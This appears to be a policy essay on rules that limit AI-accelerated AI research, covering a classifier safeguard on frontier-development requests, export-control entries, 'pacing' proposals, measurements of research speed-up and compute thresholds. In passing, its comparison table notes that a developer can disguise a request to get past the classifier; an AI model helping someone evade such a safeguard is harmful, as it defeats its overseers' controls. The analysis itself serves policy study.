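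Visible fallback solves much of this problem, because an evaluator can count how often the model switches. Anthropic reported that 20.9 per cent of Fable's attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of practical computing tasks, fell back to Opus 4.8 after a safeguard stopped them. That figure covers all the safeguards, so the share due to the limit on AI development is unknown. Fable scored 84.3 per cent on the test, compared with 88 per cent for Mythos 5. Some evaluators can also arrange special access, as the testing organisation METR did for Mythos 5, but many cannot.

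Builders of open models are the hardest group to classify. They write pretraining pipelines and distributed training software, which is the work Anthropic set out to limit. Once they release a model, anyone can remove its safeguards. This makes them a risk by Anthropic's reasoning. Lambert argues that they make AI safer because people outside a few companies can study open models and spread an understanding of the technology.

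An exemption like those in export law would not settle this disagreement. The Wassenaar exemption for vulnerability disclosure works because manufacturers can repair the flaws reported to them, which reduces the danger. A faster training method speeds up everyone who learns of it, including careless developers, whatever its inventor intended. Publishing the method would make this problem worse, although publication is what freed cryptographers from licensing. Nobody has written an exemption that protects open AI research while also slowing AI development.

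### The rule in December 2026

On the help page for its Fable models, Anthropic now describes the limit as covering "a narrow set" of tasks. The main changes since June are these:

| | First version, 9 June | Revised card, 11 June | Help page, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of limited work | Pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure, accelerator design | The same three | Distributed training infrastructure, accelerator design, kernels for certain non-standard chips |
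| What the user gets | A weakened answer from Fable | An answer from Opus 4.8, or a block with a stated reason | An answer from Opus 5, or a block |
| Whether the user is told | No | Yes | Yes |
| Published figures | 0.03% of traffic, under 0.1% of organisations | None | None |

The examples no longer include pretraining pipelines, which suggests the rule has become narrower. But Anthropic introduces both lists with phrases like "such as", so a request about pretraining may still trigger the classifier. Kernels, the new item, are small programs that run a model's heaviest calculations directly on a chip. Anthropic does not name the non-standard chips. The wording could be aimed at Chinese developers, who have trouble buying the usual American chips because of export controls, which would fit what Zvi reported about foreign adversaries. It could also apply to a start-up or university testing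 a new chip.

The fallback model has also improved, from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. A blocked user gets Opus instead of Fable, and the gap between them is wider on harder tasks. At the June release, Fable 5 scored 95 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software repairs, and Opus 4.8 scored 88.6 per cent. On the hardest part of FrontierCode, a more demanding test, the scores were 29.3 and 13.4 per cent. Both tests measure general programming, so they are only a rough guide to how much a blocked user loses in AI research.

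Anthropic warned in June that making the safeguard visible would mean more false positives for a while. By September, frontier development was one of the three categories with the lowest false-positive rates, but the company has not published the actual rate.

Anthropic charges for blocked requests in those categories to discourage coordinated attacks on its safeguards, so researchers also pay when the classifier blocks their requests by mistake.

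People can report a mistaken block, and Anthropic says it uses the reports to improve its classifiers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 introduces programmes that relax the safeguards for vetted life scientists and, soon, security professionals, but the company has announced no such programme for AI research. A safety researcher whose work resembles frontier development therefore cannot arrange permission in advance.

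### Limits at other companies

No other large AI company is publicly known to have a similar limit. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement as a possible source of severe harm because it could make AI harder to control. OpenAI also promises not to deploy a model with very dangerous abilities until it has built sufficient safeguards. These commitments do not show that it blocks or weakens answers when customers ask for help training a model.

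If other companies do not restrict this help, a developer who cannot get it from Fable can use one of their models instead. The developer then loses only the advantage Fable has over those models, which shrinks as competitors catch up. As with encryption in the 1990s, one supplier's controls can still cause delay while that supplier is clearly ahead.

### Effects still unmeasured

No public evidence shows that the limit has slowed any developer. The hidden version ran for a few days at most, and Fable was then unavailable until 1 July. Since then, a blocked developer has been able to use Opus, try another company's model or write the code by hand, and outsiders cannot see how much time this adds. The companies that could measure the delay are breaking Anthropic's terms, so they are unlikely to publish the results.

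The amount of legitimate research the limit has blocked is also unknown. Zvi reported that many people on social media were confident the true share of traffic affected in June was well above Anthropic's estimate of 0.03 per cent, but he cited no data to support them. Anthropic has not updated the estimate since it widened the safeguard. It could publish how many requests the classifier flags, what kinds of organisation send them and how many complaints of mistaken blocking proved correct, without revealing exactly what triggers the classifier.

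## Legal definitions for AI models and automated AI research, 2025 to 2026

In its June 2026 order, Commerce named two models but did not specify which others might be dangerous enough to need a licence. The US government had already tried to define such models in January 2025, in a large rule on AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added entry 4E091 to the control list to cover the weights of the most advanced models. BIS never enforced the entry and deleted it in November 2026.

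### Entry 4E091

The entry covered closed-weight models, whose developers do not publish the weights, if they were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. Engineers estimate the total for a language model as roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. A model with a trillion weights would reach the limit after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

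BIS explained that the weights are the part of a model worth guarding, because the designs and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct. Chips are bulky, but a thief can copy weights and send them anywhere at once. The rule therefore required a licence to send these weights to any foreign country. Companies based in 18 friendly countries and territories, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could use a licence exception.

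The rule put no new limits on using a model through an app or an API. A customer in Brazil could still query a controlled model, but its developer would have needed a licence to store the weights in a Brazilian data centre. The June 2026 order did nearly the reverse by stopping foreigners from using models whose weights stayed on the company's servers.

Developers did not need a licence to publish a model's weights either, although they had to apply for one before sending unpublished weights to a secure facility abroad. BIS said this followed its general practice, and that the rule addressed "only the starkest risks". The exemption protected open research completely, as the exemption for printed code had protected cryptographers, but it gave the government no control over a dangerous model that someone chose to publish.

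An official cannot check the 10²⁶ figure by examining the item, even though the figure looks more precise than a phrase like "specially designed". An inspector can measure a tank's gun, but a file of weights does not show how much arithmetic produced it, so the official needs the developer's training records. The figure is also only a proxy for BIS's stated concerns, which were military uses, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and mass surveillance. A model above the threshold would need a licence even if it only translated novels, while a smaller model trained to break into computers would not.

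Companies were due to start complying with the AI Diffusion rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The formal repeal came 18 months later, on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes uncertainty in the meantime about which parts still applied. The regulations still formally contained a definition of controlled models when Commerce acted against Fable and Mythos, but the department used a private letter and other legal grounds. Since the repeal, the US control list has had no separate entry for model weights.

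China, by contrast, issued a draft control list in October 2026, Announcement No. 48, with thresholds for model weights and an entry on offensive cyber capability. The American entry had no equivalent of the cyber entry, which comes closer to the actual danger because it could cover a small model that hacks well. But officials can apply such an entry only by testing the model, and the result depends on how hard the tester tries. The search system described on APNIC's blog used public models to reproduce findings that Anthropic had showcased from a restricted one. A model might therefore pass an official's test and fail it a month later, after somebody had written a better program to direct it.

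### What it would mean to "pace" AI research

None of these entries covers the process of building better models. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They claimed that the companies were close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that having the option to pace it was a good response. Their letter does not define "pace" or give detailed arguments for these claims.

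The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, examined the letter and tried to define the word in a way a government could use. It found the first claim uncertain but supported by evidence. In one open-ended project on AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have predicted full automation by 2028, while METR, using a simple forecast, projected that AI would do over 99 per cent of the tasks by 2032. IFP thought the other two claims rested more on qualitative arguments, but took them seriously enough to recommend preparing now.

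Under IFP's version of pacing, the government, with expert advice, would specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move computing power and staff to other work, such as deploying existing models more widely, making models safer, or strengthening society's defences against them.

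IFP's definition would still allow AI to improve much faster than it does today, as long as a jump on the scale of Claude Mythos did not arrive every day. IFP also argues that thresholds could help people who disagree about the future agree on a rule. Someone who expects no explosion in AI progress gives up little by accepting a limit they think nobody will ever reach.

As of December 2026, the definition still lacks its most important part, the thresholds, so "pacing" is not yet a complete rule. IFP leaves open whether the thresholds should depend on the speed of research, the kind of ability under development or something else. It wants CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to draft guidelines that would include thresholds and the level of human oversight required, but it does not ask anyone to commit to following them. Drafting guidelines before seeking commitments is reasonable,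 since a bad threshold would be hard to withdraw once companies had planned around it.

The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would require reports about certain models that companies use only internally. These include a model that "when unprompted" has shown it can "materially accelerate or automate the research, development, evaluation, engineering, or improvement" of advanced AI. Each company could read "materially" differently, which is also the weakness of "specially designed". "When unprompted" may exclude the most common case, in which an AI agent speeds up research because an engineer has told it to. On a literal reading, a model that doubled a company's progress by following instructions would not count.

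### Measuring whether research has sped up

A legal limit on the speed of AI research would require measuring that speed. METR tried to measure it at Anthropic and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* in November. With access to internal data, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It judged that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

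Outsiders can read that conclusion but not most of the material METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up too. That reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how a company doubled its pace is partly a set of instructions for doing the same, much as a full bug report is partly a set of instructions for exploiting the bug. A regulator could read the evidence in confidence, as METR did, but rival companies and foreign governments could not, and they would want proof before slowing down themselves.

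Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that its progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment. In November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported.

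These findings could all be true. The companies may differ, and AI can contribute a lot to progress without speeding it up, for instance if the easy discoveries are running out. But the two assessments used different measures, and DeepMind assessed itself. Independent data have not settled the matter. IFP notes that Epoch AI's benchmarking showed no recent acceleration as of August, whereas Anthropic's own benchmarking showed its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend line. In November, Epoch found that Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten the earlier trend, but a single model can do that without a lasting change of pace.

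Even with perfect data, applying a speed limit requires deciding how much of a speedup to attribute to AI. Suppose a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on some scale and now gain 20, while its computing budget has also tripled. AI assistance accounts for 2 of the 20 points if the extra computing power alone would have raised the gain to 18, but for 8 if it would have raised the gain only to 12. Nobody can rerun the year without the AI agents, so the answer depends on a model of what would have happened.

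The wording of the threshold matters as much as the data. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress that applies if the company observes or expects the acceleration. In a 10 November filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. METR, reviewing much the same period, thought a doubling had already happened and said Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Under a law that counted only observed acceleration, the company could have been over the limit by METR's assessment but under it by Anthropic's.

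IFP lists information that would make such disputes easier to settle, including how often people review each type of task that a company gives to AI, how much computing power goes to AI-designed experiments, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. Companies could report most of this without describing any research method. American law requires hardly any of it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make large developers publish safety frameworks that extend to internal models, but according to IFP neither requires disclosures specific to automated research.

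### One request under four kinds of rule

A rule against dangerous AI research can restrict an artefact, such as a file of model weights; an activity, such as writing certain kinds of code; an outcome, such as progress above a certain speed; or the computing power that the work needs. Applying each approach to the same ordinary case shows how they differ. Penetration-testing tools and software updaters were similar test cases for the 2013 text on intrusion software.

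Suppose a university team in the United States is studying whether safety training removes a hidden flaw they planted in a small language model. They need to train the model hundreds of times, and they rent 16 Nvidia H100 chips. They ask a commercial AI agent to rewrite their training code so that each run takes half as long, and they plan to publish the new code with their results.

**Artefact.** Entry 4E091 would not have affected the team. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at low precision, and real training achieves perhaps 40 per cent of that. Even if the team spent a whole month training a single model on sixteen H100s, it would use about 3 × 10²² operations, one three-thousandth of the limit. The agent's own model might be over the limit, but its weights would stay with the provider. The entry covered the transfer of finished models, not help with making new ones, so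 it also would not have affected a careless company that asked the same agent for the same code.

**Activity.** A rule based on activity could restrict the team's work, because the code divides training among several chips and "distributed training infrastructure" is on Anthropic's list of limited tasks. A classifier that reads only the code cannot detect its safety purpose. If the researchers state that purpose, the provider has to decide whether to believe them, since a company racing to build a larger model could make the same claim. The rule's main advantage is that it can apply before any harm occurs, but the work it judges looks the same whoever does it. An exemption for safety research would help the team but weaken the rule, because careless developers could use the published code too.

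A limit defined by outcome, meaning how much AI accelerates research, would not affect the team at first, because work on 16 chips does not advance the frontier. But if a large company adopts the published code and finishes its next model a month early, the team has contributed to the restricted outcome without knowing it. A sensible law would place the duty on the large company, as the AI Incident Reporting Act does with reports about companies' internal models. The university would then have no duty, but the law could not apply until the speed-up was established, which may take months, and by then the company would already have the better model.

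A rule based on computing power counts the chips in use, and 16 is very few. Officials can check the count from invoices and electricity bills without reading anybody's code. But the rule does not measure what the agent achieved. Once the runs take half as long, 16 chips can do the work that 32 did before.

| What the rule restricts | Effect on the university team | What a careless developer can still do | What an official has to check |
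|---|---|---|---|
| Artefact | None | Use the agent's code to train a new model | The developer's training records |
| Activity | Probably an answer from a weaker model, or none | Disguise the request or use another provider | The purpose of each request |
| Outcome | None directly | Continue until someone proves the speed-up | What progress would have been without AI |
| Computing power | None | Get more from the chips it is allowed | The number and type of chips |

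The four can be combined. A law could use computing power to decide who has duties, and then apply the tests of activities and results only to those companies. The university would stay outside the rule without proving its good intentions. IFP's proposals take a similar approach by focusing on a small number of frontier companies. The drawback is that a clever group with few chips would also stay outside the rule, and such a group becomes more dangerous over time as AI agents find more efficient methods.

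### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The rule that repealed 4E091 also created a new control on computing power. Since October 2022 the United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in a data centre elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had left this possibility open because its old advisory opinions on remote use covered rented computing capacity as well as software, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the new control is meant to stop companies from using such rentals to avoid the limits on shipping chips.

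BIS did this through an end-use control on the chips, the new § 744.24, without declaring that renting a computer is an export. Anyone who exports advanced chips, or passes them on abroad, needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies from Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A company counts as being from one of these places if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

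Morrison Foerster explains that the control still applies after the chips are first sold. If a data centre in Malaysia buys them for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese developer above the limit, that change can also require a licence. The control also covers chips that a foreign manufacturer puts into a machine with little other American content, because the usual minimum share of American content does not apply. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

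The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or TPP, added up across the data centre. TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the limit. The university team's 16 chips would reach about 2 per cent of it.

The rule counts "linked data centres" together if they share resources and work as a unified whole, so an operator cannot stay under the limit just by dividing its chips among several buildings. This approach suits the training of one large model, which needs fast connections between the chips. But automated AI research also involves large numbers of small, separate experiments, and a company could run those in unconnected data centres that each stay below the limit.

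A second part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass them on. US-based companies are exempt from this part if monthly reports are filed on their purchases, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

Computing power is practical to regulate because chips are physical objects and data centre operators know how many they have. Officials also do not have to decide whether a request is for attack or defence, or whether a model is dangerous, so the rule avoids most of the arguments over definitions that surrounded intrusion software. The hard question becomes who the customer is, and cloud companies will have to trace who ultimately owns the firms that rent from them.

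The rule does not cover model weights, since it removed the only entry that named them. It does not seem to stop a programmer in Shanghai from querying an American model over the internet, because, according to Wiley, it narrows BIS's earlier position on remote access without entirely overturning it. So it settles nothing about the June order, which treated the use of a hosted model as an export. The rule also does not affect research inside American companies, including the automated research that the July letter was about.

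Within its scope, the rule hardly considers what customers do with the computing power. It exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social networks use, but a Chinese company that wants a thousand chips to search for new drugs faces the same limit as one that wants them for a hacking model. BIS could license the drug search, but the company renting out the chips would have to apply and wait. The rule took effect on 19 November and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so anyone harmed by mistake can object only after the rule already applies.

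### How fixed thresholds wear out

Limits on computing power become outdated, as the 40-bit limit on encryption keys did, but for AI this happens in two ways. Hardware gets cheaper, so ordinary users gradually reach a limit that once applied only to very large organizations. Training methods also get more efficient, so developers below the limit can build models that used to require far more computing power.

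BIS described the first trend in its 2025 rule, noting that leading developers were increasing the scale of their training several-fold each year. A limit of 10²⁶ operations would have covered more models every year, including many that were no longer remarkable.

The second trend works against the purpose of the rule. If we assume, for illustration, that better methods cut the operations needed for the same ability to a third each year, an ability that first took *C* operations takes *C*/3ᵗ after *t* years. A developer who rents computing power just below the November limit of 12 million TPP can run about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ eight-bit operations a second. At 40 per cent efficiency, that gives about 1.9 × 10²⁵ useful operations a year.

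| Years after the limit is set | Operations needed for the same ability | Time needed just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 5.3 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 21 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 7 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 10 weeks |

At the start, the limit makes it pointless to train a model of that size on rented chips, because the model would be out of date long before training finished. Three years later, the same limit delays the developer by about three months. If AI agents find better training methods faster than people did, the limit becomes ineffective sooner, which is a particular problem for a rule meant to restrain automated AI research.

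How much this matters depends on the government's goal. A company with a hundred times as many chips can use the same better methods, so the limit may still keep Chinese developers behind American ones, which is closer to the stated purpose of the chip controls. The limit is less useful for keeping every careless developer below a dangerous level of ability, because that level stays the same as the leading models improve.

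Officials change these thresholds for commercial and diplomatic reasons as well as technical ones. The 2025 rule put chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more in the most restricted group. A rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 eased licence review for many chips going to China with a TPP of up to 21,000, more than four times as high. It requires, among other conditions, that a product's shipments to China and Macau stay within half of what its American customers receive, and that buyers screen for unauthorised remote users. The change loosened the limit, although efficiency gains alone would have been a reason to tighten it.

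Tightening a computing limit to keep up with better methods would eventually bring small research teams under it, which computing thresholds were supposed to avoid. If efficiency triples every year, holding developers to the same ability for three years means cutting the limit from 12 million TPP to about 440,000, or 28 H100s. After a fourth year the limit would be nine H100s, and a general rule at that level would cover the university team with 16.
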